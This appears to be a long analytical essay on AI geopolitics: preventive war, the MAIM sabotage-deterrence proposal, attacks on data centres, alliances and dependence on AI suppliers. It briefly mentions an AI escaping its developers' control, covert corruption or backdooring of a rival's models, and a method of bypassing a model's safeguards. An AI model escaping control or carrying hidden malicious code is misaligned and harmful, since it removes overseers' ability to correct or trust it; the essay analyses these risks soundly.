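These findings probably understate how cautious a state lagging in AI would be. Israel and the United States were much stronger than the countries they bombed, and those countries had no nuclear weapons. If China attacked American data centres, it would be the weaker side and would be attacking a nuclear-armed state.

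Weaker states sometimes attack stronger ones. In 1904 Japan went to war with Russia and won, although its own chief of staff had put the chance of success at fifty-fifty. Fearon uses the case to show how secrecy can prevent a deal. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan was too weak to fight, and Japan couldn't prove otherwise without revealing its plans.

The attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 fits the commitment problem better. Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to shrink from about 70 percent of American strength that year to about 30 percent by 1944, and an American oil embargo was running down their fuel stocks. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) count Japan as a rising power and object that Fearon's and Powell's models predict such a state will keep the peace. But a state that is rising over decades can still expect to be weaker in three years.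 Japan's defeat also shows that striking early can be a terrible mistake even when a state has a strong reason to do it.

### Why most shifts in power pass peacefully

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, his claim leaves out shifts in power that did not lead to war. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, and Britain responded mostly by settling its disputes in the Americas. China's rise since the 1980s has been much faster, and the United States has not attacked it.

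Both shifts took decades, so neither Britain nor the United States ever faced a year when waiting meant losing everything. Forecasts of a state's power are also unreliable. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's army would be too strong within a few years, but by 1917 the Russian state had collapsed under the strain of war. A government that remembers such mistakes will want better evidence than rapidly rising AI test scores before striking first.

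Even in 1914, fear of the future was only part of the cause of war. Germany would have liked Russia to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon notes that nobody could have enforced such a promise once Russia was stronger. When the crisis began, German leaders still hoped that Russia would let Austria punish Serbia. Fearon thinks their fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk a war, and mistakes about what the other governments would do helped cause it. A lagging state today might likewise start a confrontation it expected to win without fighting.

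Governments can also prevent an attack by sharing the gains. Under the old European practice of compensation, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Fearon shows that a rising state can benefit from giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength if this saves it from an attack. The state leading in AI could likewise share access to its models or chips, but it would have to do so before it became dominant, while the lagging state could still use what it received.

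A declining state can also try measures short of war. Yoder argues in *Hedging for Better Bets* that limited containment can help it learn whether the rising state is hostile, since a rising state under some pressure gains less by pretending to be friendly. If the United States took the lead, China could test its intentions this way by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many weapons and electronics need. The restrictions would also slow the United States a little, at far less risk than a missile strike.

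The risk and expense of acting matter as much as the size of the shift in power. A government that would never risk a nuclear war to stop a rival's AI project might still risk a deniable hack. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program only modestly, but it was cheap and Iran did not respond by bombing anyone. If the leading state's advantage lasts only half a year, a few months of delay could be worth far more to a lagging state than they were to the states trying to stop Iran.

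## Sabotaging a rival's AI programme

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that the threat to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI could itself keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

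"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would have reason to attack a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival could control the AI. If the rival kept control, it could dominate everyone else. If it lost control, the AI might endanger every country. The paper argues that the threat of such attacks, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would deter governments because they have a lot to lose. It wouldn't deter terrorists, so the paper also proposes keeping advanced chips and dangerous models out of their hands.

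They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies made AI research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

### From spying to missiles

A state would first spy on its rival's AI developers. It could then try covert sabotage, such as stealing the model or spoiling its training so that the finished version performs poorly. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so the developer might blame bad luck. If covert sabotage failed, the state could openly hack data centres or the power plants that supply them. Missile strikes would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

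They also think a leader would struggle to protect itself. No country can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during construction, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff once finished.

For the standoff to be stable, each side must know what the other would do at each step, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. States should get better at sabotaging AI by hacking, so that they are less tempted to use missiles. They should put data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile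 defences.

Some of this advice could backfire. Putting a data centre in the desert endangers fewer civilians, but a rival would also have fewer qualms about bombing it, so the move could make an attack more likely. Security is an even harder problem, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep model weights away from criminals, but MAIM works only if foreign spies can get in. IAPS accepts that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose the highest grade of cybersecurity at AI companies. A developer would then need enough security to stop criminals but not Chinese intelligence, which could steal the model once it had access.

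### One estimate of the odds

In the IAPS analysis, Oscar Delaney broke the argument into claims and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He assumed that the United States was ahead and China was behind, though he noted that Russia might have more reason to attack because it can't compete in AI.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | about 70% |
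| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

These multiply to about 25 percent, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But by his own definitions, there is a 42 percent chance that the attacks alone would cause that delay, even if the United States refused to back down. Since America's lead is only about half a year, a six-month delay could erase it even if MAIM failed as a deterrent.

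The numbers are the judgements of one researcher, who had already criticised MAIM with his colleague Peter Wildeford. The estimates are most useful for showing where the argument is weak.

### Whether Beijing fears American superintelligence

Delaney uses "nearly powerless" to mean that the Communist Party would lose control of China or that China would stop being a great power. China's nuclear weapons are a strong reason to doubt that either would happen. But Chinese leaders would have a motive for sabotage if they merely believed it, and an American AI that escaped control would threaten them even if their missiles still worked.

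Wildeford and Delaney objected that the two countries are only months apart, so neither may ever gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one soon after it began, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this. That is a reason for a cautious government to prepare for the possibility, but it needs much more confidence before it attacks a nuclear power.

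It also isn't clear how much Beijing thinks about superintelligence. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) considers four ways of interpreting China's approach and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

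Other specialists are more definite, but they disagree. Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 fits his view, since it sets targets for how widely people and firms should adopt AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces an interest in general intelligence through party documents back to 2017. The question is hard to settle partly because the same Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and partly because outsiders see little of what China's military is working on.

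A government can fear a weapon that it isn't trying to build. But if Chinese officials doubt that today's kind of AI leads to superintelligence, they may not take American progress seriously until it is too late to interfere. Delaney mentions this possibility, and his 70 percent estimate assumes that China will become more aware of the danger over the next few years, so it would be too high for China as it is in 2026.

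### What outsiders can see

A government that fears superintelligence still has to detect a rival's progress towards it. Since satellite photographs don't show what a model can do, the government would have to rely on spies. Spying on AI developers is probably not very hard at the moment. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax", and Delaney doubts that the United States could stop China from following its technical progress.

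Wildeford, Delaney and another critic, David Abecassis, questioned whether governments would have the foresight to act on what they learned. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks are routine work for intelligence agencies, and that Chinese analysts are surely as alert as American ones. Their answer is convincing about the preparations, but a political leader would still have to order the attack, and that leader may have thought very little about AI.

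The leader would also have trouble using a recursion as a red line, because research becomes automated gradually. On Anthropic's index, for example, Claude already led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. A rival watching that share rise would have to decide whether to act at 50 percent, at 90, or only when people were no longer involved. Delaney points out that the United States could also expand its data centres and training runs in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack.

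Abecassis argued that if a recursion took only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, rivals would have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years. Even then, the time to respond could be short. If research ran ten times faster, and a rival needed three months to be sure of what it was seeing and another month to act, the leader would by then have made more than three years' worth of progress at the old pace. Hendrycks and Khoja suggested that states could agree on an earlier red line to leave a larger safety margin. But an earlier line would lead states to attack more projects that were never going to become dangerous.

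False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose one in ten suspicious projects is dangerous, and a rival's intelligence service identifies 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 20 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, it would raise 27 alarms, 18 of them false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong two times out of three.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Jason Ross Arnold similarly warned of sudden jumps in AI ability that rivals fail to anticipate. Hendrycks and Khoja agreed that both dangers are real but argued that the race to superintelligence would create them with or without MAIM. They also wrote that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

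Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) describes an incentive to attack that would exist even if nobody had named it. But it also includes advice to build better tools for sabotage and to treat their use as legitimate. Governments that took this advice would probably use those tools more often, including on bad intelligence. The proposed transparency might prevent more mistakes than the tools caused, but only if rivals agreed to it.

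Several critics also said that deterrence can't work without precise red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney makes the same argument about Russian flights near NATO countries, since Russia doesn't know exactly what would get its aircraft shot down.

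Those examples show that a government can stay vague about its response. But everyone can see a blackout or a jet crossing a border, while a recursion might happen inside a building without anyone outside knowing. A threat is much weaker if the other side thinks it can cross the line unnoticed.

### What it would take to stop a programme

Developing the best AI models takes huge amounts of hardware concentrated in very few places. The Modern War Institute at West Point says much of the economy could come to depend on a few dozen enormous data-centre campuses. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes some data centres as the size of small cities, hard to hide and extremely expensive to defend. Their owners planned for floods and hackers but did not plan for missile attacks.

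The leader could spread its computing over more sites. Google has trained some of its Gemini models across several data centres, although distance slows the constant exchange of data that training needs. The leader could also move chips from customer services to research. If a company used 30 percent of its chips for research and the rest for chatbots and other services, an attacker could destroy 70 percent of all its chips and the company could, in principle, still do as much research as before. To be sure of slowing the research, the attacker would have to hit the commercial data centres as well, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid.

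Copies of the model are an even bigger problem for a saboteur. A developer normally saves its model at regular points during training, so it can resume an interrupted run from the last good copy. A finished model is a set of files that the leader can store in several countries. Bombing one data centre would leave the copies elsewhere intact, and any other large group of suitable chips could run them. Physical attacks are therefore much more useful before a dangerous model exists than after.

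Secretly corrupting a rival's models may do more lasting harm because the developer can't be sure which copies are sound. Delaney suggests that even a false claim by China to have hidden malicious code in American models might make the Pentagon hesitate to let them control weapons. Enough testing could weaken such a claim, but it would also cause some of the delay the lagging state wants.

The delay caused by physical damage would depend mostly on how quickly the country could replace its chips. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had turned an old factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days. Replacing the chips could take longer, since a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. If a country's stock of AI chips doubled every year, destroying half of it would set the total back by one year, and destroying three-quarters would set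 it back by two. Research would lose less time, because the scientists and their ideas would survive. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could prolong the delay by blocking the supply of chips for months or years. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off that supply, but it could also start a war.

A determined state could probably delay a rival's programme by several months, and perhaps by a year or two if it was willing to use missiles. It is much less likely to be able to stop the programme for good.

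### Retaliation

Delaney lists attacks that are not on the escalation ladder Hendrycks and colleagues describe, including assassinating researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across the country. He thinks China would be far less likely to choose these than cyberattacks, which states already routinely carry out against each other.

Firing missiles at American soil would be especially dangerous for China because its known intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads. If China launched one at a data centre in Virginia, the United States couldn't tell from radar whether it carried an ordinary explosive instead. The president would have less than half an hour to decide how to respond to what looked like a nuclear attack. China could reduce that risk by using saboteurs, but they could do less damage and might get caught.

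Delaney expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, so the government would prefer to negotiate. China might also offer to limit its own AI in return. He thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. American leaders could still see a concession as weakness, or assume China was bluffing, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Delaney puts the chance of an American retreat at 60 percent, which seems reasonable for a negotiated slowdown after limited cyberattacks but too optimistic if Chinese missiles had killed Americans.

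### Why it is a weaker deterrent than nuclear weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the name MAIM to echo mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. The resemblance is limited.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What would bring an attack | A nuclear attack | An AI project that looks dangerous |
| How visible that is | Very | Often hidden, and a matter of degree |
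| What the victim loses | Its cities and much of its population | Usually months or years of work |
| Whether it can start again | Hardly | Yes, if it keeps its people and copies |
| Gain from acting first | Small if both sides can retaliate | Possibly the lead in AI |

Rehman and his colleagues made a sharp objection to MAIM. A state that halts its project loses the project, and a state that suffers an attack loses it too, so it might as well keep going and hope. Abecassis likewise argued that an attack wouldn't cost a determined rival enough to put it off. A little arithmetic shows how serious this is. Let V be the value of success, q the chance that sabotage stops the project, and C whatever else the attack costs, such as wrecked buildings or a wider war. Compared with halting, racing is worthwhile if

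(1 − q) × V > q × C

If C is zero, the leader does better by racing unless sabotage is certain to work. To deter the leader, C must be at least 11 percent of V if sabotage works nine times in ten, and at least as large as V if it works half the time. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because losing its cities would far outweigh almost anything a state could win in a war. The calculation slightly overstates how well MAIM deters, since a state that halts may also see its rival win the race.

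Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat can help without stopping the project. It would force the leader to spend money on protection and might steer it towards less risky methods. A leader that fortified its data centres and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify harsher steps. This would raise C, and it could work. But harsher steps mean missiles or threats against other targets, so a stronger MAIM deterrent relies more on the ordinary risk of war between nuclear powers.

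Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that MAIM could match the reliability of nuclear retaliation, partly because the victim may not know who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it doesn't have to know, because MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds, which they compare to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, and a leading state can fear sabotage without knowing who will carry it out. That is true if the only purpose is to delay the project, but they also want to use attacks to signal to the leading state that it has crossed a line. The signal is much weaker if the state doesn't know who attacked, and it is lost if the state mistakes the sabotage for a software fault.

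The comparison with Iran isn't entirely encouraging either, because a state may have to keep attacking. If each attack delayed a rival by six months, a five-year delay would take ten successful attacks. If each had an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about 11 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to last for decades. They hope it will give states a few years to negotiate a more stable arrangement, with ways to verify compliance.

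A state could also gain by sabotaging first. If the leader is six months ahead and the laggard secretly delays the leader's programme by a year, the laggard ends up six months ahead, and the former leader has the same reason to sabotage it in return. Each side might then act early for fear of being sabotaged first. A nuclear power has much less to gain from striking first as long as its rival can retaliate. The laggard could ease tensions by pausing its own programme, but the former leader would want proof of the pause.

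Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect international norms to change, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But both sides can claim self-defence. The leading state can say it only wants to cure diseases or stay ahead of a dictatorship, and a secret programme gives outsiders little evidence either way.

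MAIM therefore seems better as a warning than as a plan for keeping the peace. Hendrycks and Khoja argue convincingly that a visible race to superintelligence would tempt rivals to sabotage it, and that this should worry anyone who wants the United States to race. Their argument that the threat of sabotage would make the leader stop is less convincing. Delaney's analysis suggests that people's preferences will partly depend on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to control superintelligence without extra time, and how much they would mind sharing the future with China.

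### An American plan to intervene

Most discussions of MAIM cast the United States as the victim. Stokes also considered the reverse, in which China has a surprise breakthrough and the United States has to decide what to do. CNAS divides the competition into four phases:

1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is about to get it.
3. One state has it and the other doesn't.
4. Both states have it.

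States are probably most tempted to sabotage a rival in the second phase, when the danger seems close and the rival has no finished model to copy. Once the rival has AGI, a saboteur would have to destroy every copy, and the AGI could help defend them. But Stokes warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government might think it was in the second phase when it was in the first or the third.

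The former Obama administration official quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. He also wants Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI if China gets there first. He lists sabotage by infiltration or hacking among a lagging state's options and says it might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He puts missiles and bombs last and calls them the most dangerous option.

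Press coverage made this sound more aggressive than it was. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented an option as a demand. Both articles also said that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but CNAS says he assumes it for the sake of analysis and makes no judgement about whether it will arrive. TechRadar reasonably asked whether the same argument would entitle China to bomb American data centres.

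William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking Chinese data centres over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness". *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, called talk of such strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted how close CNAS is to official Washington. An editorial doesn't show what Chinese planners think. But if Beijing described a real attack in the same terms, it would be hard to treat the attack as a measured signal about AI. The norms that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for are clearly not in place yet.

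An exercise is still sensible, because it would cost little and might show officials how weak their intelligence was before they had to rely on it. It should also include the Chinese response, since planners who study only the attack could easily become overconfident.

### The data centres that Iran hit

Some states have already attacked data centres, though not to stop an AI project. On March 1, 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Brookings reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site supported American military and intelligence operations.

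The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether the damaged sites did military work or whether the strikes hindered any armed force. TechRadar's claim that the strikes knocked American military systems offline therefore goes beyond the evidence.

On March 11 the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of other facilities in the region as suitable targets, including data centres owned by Microsoft and Google. The same day a missile hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. American or Israeli forces apparently fired it, according to Georgia Tech, but there is no sign that it was a response to the attack on Amazon. In April Iran claimed to have also hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

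These strikes support the claim that data centres are easy to damage, since cheap drones got through in countries with American-made air defences. UNIDIR warns that such attacks can disrupt civilian life because the same buildings serve armies, banks and hospitals. The strikes are poor evidence of how states would retaliate, because the two sides were already at war and nobody can separate the response to the data centre attacks from the rest of the bombing.

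The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf also took place within a few hundred kilometres of Iran, near the front line of an existing war. The Modern War Institute notes that most American and Chinese data centres are inside their own countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. A strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would probably start a new war.

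## Alliances, shared access and dependence

Few governments could sabotage an American or Chinese AI programme, and even fewer could withstand the retaliation. Countries such as Germany and South Korea have no superintelligence project and no nuclear weapons, so their main decision is whether to side with the United States or China.

Political scientists say that a state balances when it allies with others against the main danger, and bandwagons when it sides with the dangerous state. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that balancing is much more common, and that states balance against threats rather than power alone. In his account, a state is more threatening if it has more people and industry, is nearby, has forces suited to attack, and seems aggressive. This explains why most rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War, although it was stronger than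 the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was closer, and they trusted Moscow less.

By that reasoning, a lead in AI wouldn't automatically turn other states against the leader. Japan could still worry more about China than about the United States, even if American AI pulled ahead. But AI weapons might make the leader more threatening, because hacking tools work at any distance and a weapon that can disarm a rival is well suited to attack. Other governments would then have to rely more on their judgement of the leader's intentions.

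Walt expected weak states to bandwagon more often, especially when they had no useful allies. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the United States had become so strong that no coalition could form to counter it. Superintelligence might leave most states similarly unable to form a coalition against the country that has it.

### What partners can add together

Balancing works if allies are stronger together. Two armies can fight side by side, but combining two mediocre AI models doesn't produce an excellent one. If China is six months behind the United States and Europe is a year behind, a joint programme would start about six months behind.

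Pooling chips may help partners less than they hope. Segal estimates in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for everyone else. If research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power, China alone would do research about 45 percent as fast as the United States. Adding every other country's chips would raise that to only 58 percent, and American companies own some of those chips.

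Nuclear forces combine more effectively. If a leading state had a 90 percent chance of disarming each of two rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would have an 81 percent chance of disarming both. But combining forces helps only if each rival would retaliate for an attack on the other. Each would also need to believe that the leading state might attack it next; otherwise, it could stay out.

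### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a coalition led by the strongest side. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested that democracies should secure the supply chain for advanced AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share its other benefits with a growing number of countries that supported them. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually decide they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

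Alliance members would get protection, new medicines and faster economic growth. In return they would have to give up some trade with rivals, which could be expensive. For example, China accounted for over a third of 2024 sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Members would probably also give up some independence, since the essay doesn't say who would control the models or decide when to use the weapons.

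The offer would look worse to China, which would have to stop competing first and then trust a much stronger coalition to keep sharing. This is the commitment problem Fearon describes. China might instead race harder, move closer to Russia or attack the coalition's data centres. Amodei compared sharing the benefits to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. But that programme also shows how sharing can go wrong, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

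The physicist Max Tegmark argued against the plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), saying that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so the race could end in disaster whichever side won. Supporters of a coalition reply that authoritarian states may build superintelligence anyway, and that a democratic lead would leave time to make it safe. The lead would have to be long enough for the coalition to slow down. If it is about half a year, as it seems to be now, the coalition would have to solve the control problem very quickly or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei's company would also be one of the coalition's main suppliers, so he has a commercial interest in the plan.

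The closest thing to his coalition so far is Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed its San Francisco Declaration, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). They promised to protect sensitive technology, rely less on risky suppliers and set up working groups. These are mostly duties for the members, and they fall far short of shared military superiority. The signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, so Washington is evidently choosing partners for what they can supply rather than how they are governed.

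### What an ally could ask for

An ally could bargain for several things in return for its support. The leader could take back any of them, but some more slowly than others.

| What the ally gets | How the leader could withdraw it | How soon the ally would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Close the ally's accounts | Within hours |
| A copy of the model on the ally's own computers | Stop sending new versions | After some months, as the copy falls behind |
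| Computing capacity | Cut off rented computers, or refuse to sell more chips | Within hours if rented, over several years if owned |
| AI-enabled weapons | Withhold satellite links, software updates or spare parts | Within minutes for a link, months for parts |
| A promise of defence | Move its forces elsewhere, or do too little in a war | Possibly not until the war |
| A say over how the leader uses its AI | Ignore the ally or change the agreement | At once |

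Superior AI could make a state's promise to defend its allies more believable. During the Cold War, Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris. A leading state with working missile defences would risk less by keeping its promise, but it might also need its allies less. NATO's treaty requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary", so a reluctant leading state could send very little help without breaking the treaty.

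A say over use is the hardest of these to enforce. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use the atomic bomb against others without the other's consent. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent. Full nuclear cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested its own bomb in 1952 and shown that it could manage without American help. A country with no frontier AI may not be able to do the same.

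### The speed limit on Ukraine's satellite links

In October 2026, a speed limit on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, disrupted Ukrainian drone operations, though some reports described the problem as an outage. On the night of October 14, Ukrainian crews began to lose contact with drones that carried Starshield terminals, while ordinary Starlink terminals kept working, according to ot.gr's *Starlink* (2026). The Starshield terminals cut out whenever they moved faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. Units lost drones worth millions of dollars and cancelled many missions.

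A Reuters explainer, *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, reports that the speed limit on Starlink hampered both fast drones that intercept Russia's jet-powered ones and attack drones aimed at targets deep behind Russian lines. According to Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, Ukraine's defence ministry said on October 24 that connections were stable again at over 400 kilometres an hour.

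It is still unclear who ordered the limit. Reuters traced the order to the White House, citing two American officials and a Western one, while the Wall Street Journal's sources said Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, gave it himself. Musk first said the US government controlled Starshield. President Trump denied any part in the decision. Musk then said Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms by using it for offensive strikes and that SpaceX had closed the "loophole", according to Mint's *Who ordered Starlink speed restrictions on Ukraine?*. But he was talking about the commercial service, so his statement doesn't fully explain what happened to the military one.

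President Zelensky thought the limit was a punishment for Ukraine's refusal to stop bombing Russian oil refineries. The drones that hit refineries don't use Starshield, which doesn't work over Russia, but the limit could still have been meant as a punishment. Krasnolutska reports in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops* that, in an interview that month, Zelensky also accused the United States of delaying Patriot interceptors and of failing several times to pass on warnings of Russian missiles.

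In November Zelensky reported new disruptions along more than 700 miles of the front. SpaceX called the reports false, according to *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026). UNN's *The US threatened to cut off SpaceX from government funding over Starshield* reports that Democrats in Congress want to investigate and have threatened to freeze money for some SpaceX projects.

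The episode is evidence about dependence on a supplier rather than about AI itself, because the satellites carry data, not a frontier model. It should still worry any ally that expects to borrow its AI. The supplier weakened one function without shutting down the rest, and for more than a week Ukraine couldn't be sure whether to bargain with a company or a president. Any control that can keep an enemy off a shared network can also restrict an ally, and Ukraine had helped to create this one. Early in 2026, when Russian drones were using Starlink, Kyiv asked Musk for help, and within a week all terminals in Ukraine lost their connection above 72 kilometres an hour.

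### Who may use Mythos

The limits on Anthropic's Mythos models are a more direct test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding software flaws, to a small group of mostly American companies. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test it. Of eight European cybersecurity agencies Politico asked, only Germany's was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not tested the model either, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

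On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed the government was reacting to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

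Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the EU's cybersecurity agency also lost access, although some companies that had tested the preview kept it. By June 27 Washington had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after the order, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to an Axios article that Ya Libnan reposted as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

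Even Britain's special position proved insecure. In late September the White House asked American companies to stop giving their models to Britain's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing The Telegraph and Politico, reports that Washington had reversed the decision by October 12. The administration had still not published its rules for licensing models, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether they barred sharing models with foreign governments.

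The June order hurt the United States because American customers lost the models too, and it had nothing to do with punishing allies. The prospect of such harm gives foreign users some protection. But that protection would shrink if companies learned to sort their users reliably by nationality, and Washington did restore access to Americans first.

An ally that loses access to the best American model can still use Chinese open-weight models. The best of these are only months behind in hacking skill, and nobody can switch off a copy that is already on the ally's own computers. Losing access would be much worse if AI progress sped up sharply.

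### What a state can do without the leader

Middle-sized powers can try to build their own AI together. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Private investors put about five times as much into American AI in 2024 alone. Segal doubts that such countries could ever catch up if models keep getting more expensive or start to improve themselves. The gigafactories would probably use American-designed chips, so Washington could refuse to sell the next batch. The gigafactories make more sense as a fallback that would let Europe run a fairly good model that nobody else controls.

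More countries can obtain cheap defensive weapons, such as Ukraine's drones. ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* reports that Ukraine successfully tested its own guidance system after the October restrictions and is developing satellites. But drones can't stop a stronger state from hacking the power grid or bombing from far away. They are most useful to a country that fears invasion by a neighbour.

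#### Supplies that the leader needs

A few smaller states control something the leader can't easily replace. Taiwan has TSMC, and the Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips.

The Netherlands and Taiwan have different kinds of leverage. If the Netherlands stopped selling chipmaking machines, existing plants would keep running for as long as they had spare parts and engineers to maintain them, so this would mainly affect plants that open years later. If Taiwan stopped selling chips, the leader would run short within months. But Taiwan relies on the United States to help it resist China, so it could hardly risk using this threat. The Netherlands is also vulnerable to American pressure, because ASML's machines contain a light source developed by the company's subsidiary in San Diego.

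A dispute over Nexperia shows how such pressure can backfire. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at this Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen because it feared the company would move technology and production abroad. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers ran short of simple but essential chips. The Dutch were trying to prevent a future loss, but China could do immediate damage. The Dutch suspended their order in November.

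This leverage will also weaken over time. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, and a superintelligent AI might help the leader design its own chipmaking machines. Fearon's analysis suggests that the suppliers should bargain while the leader still needs them. They could ask for something hard to take back, such as chips on their own soil or a copy of a model, because the leader might not keep a promise of future access once their leverage is gone.

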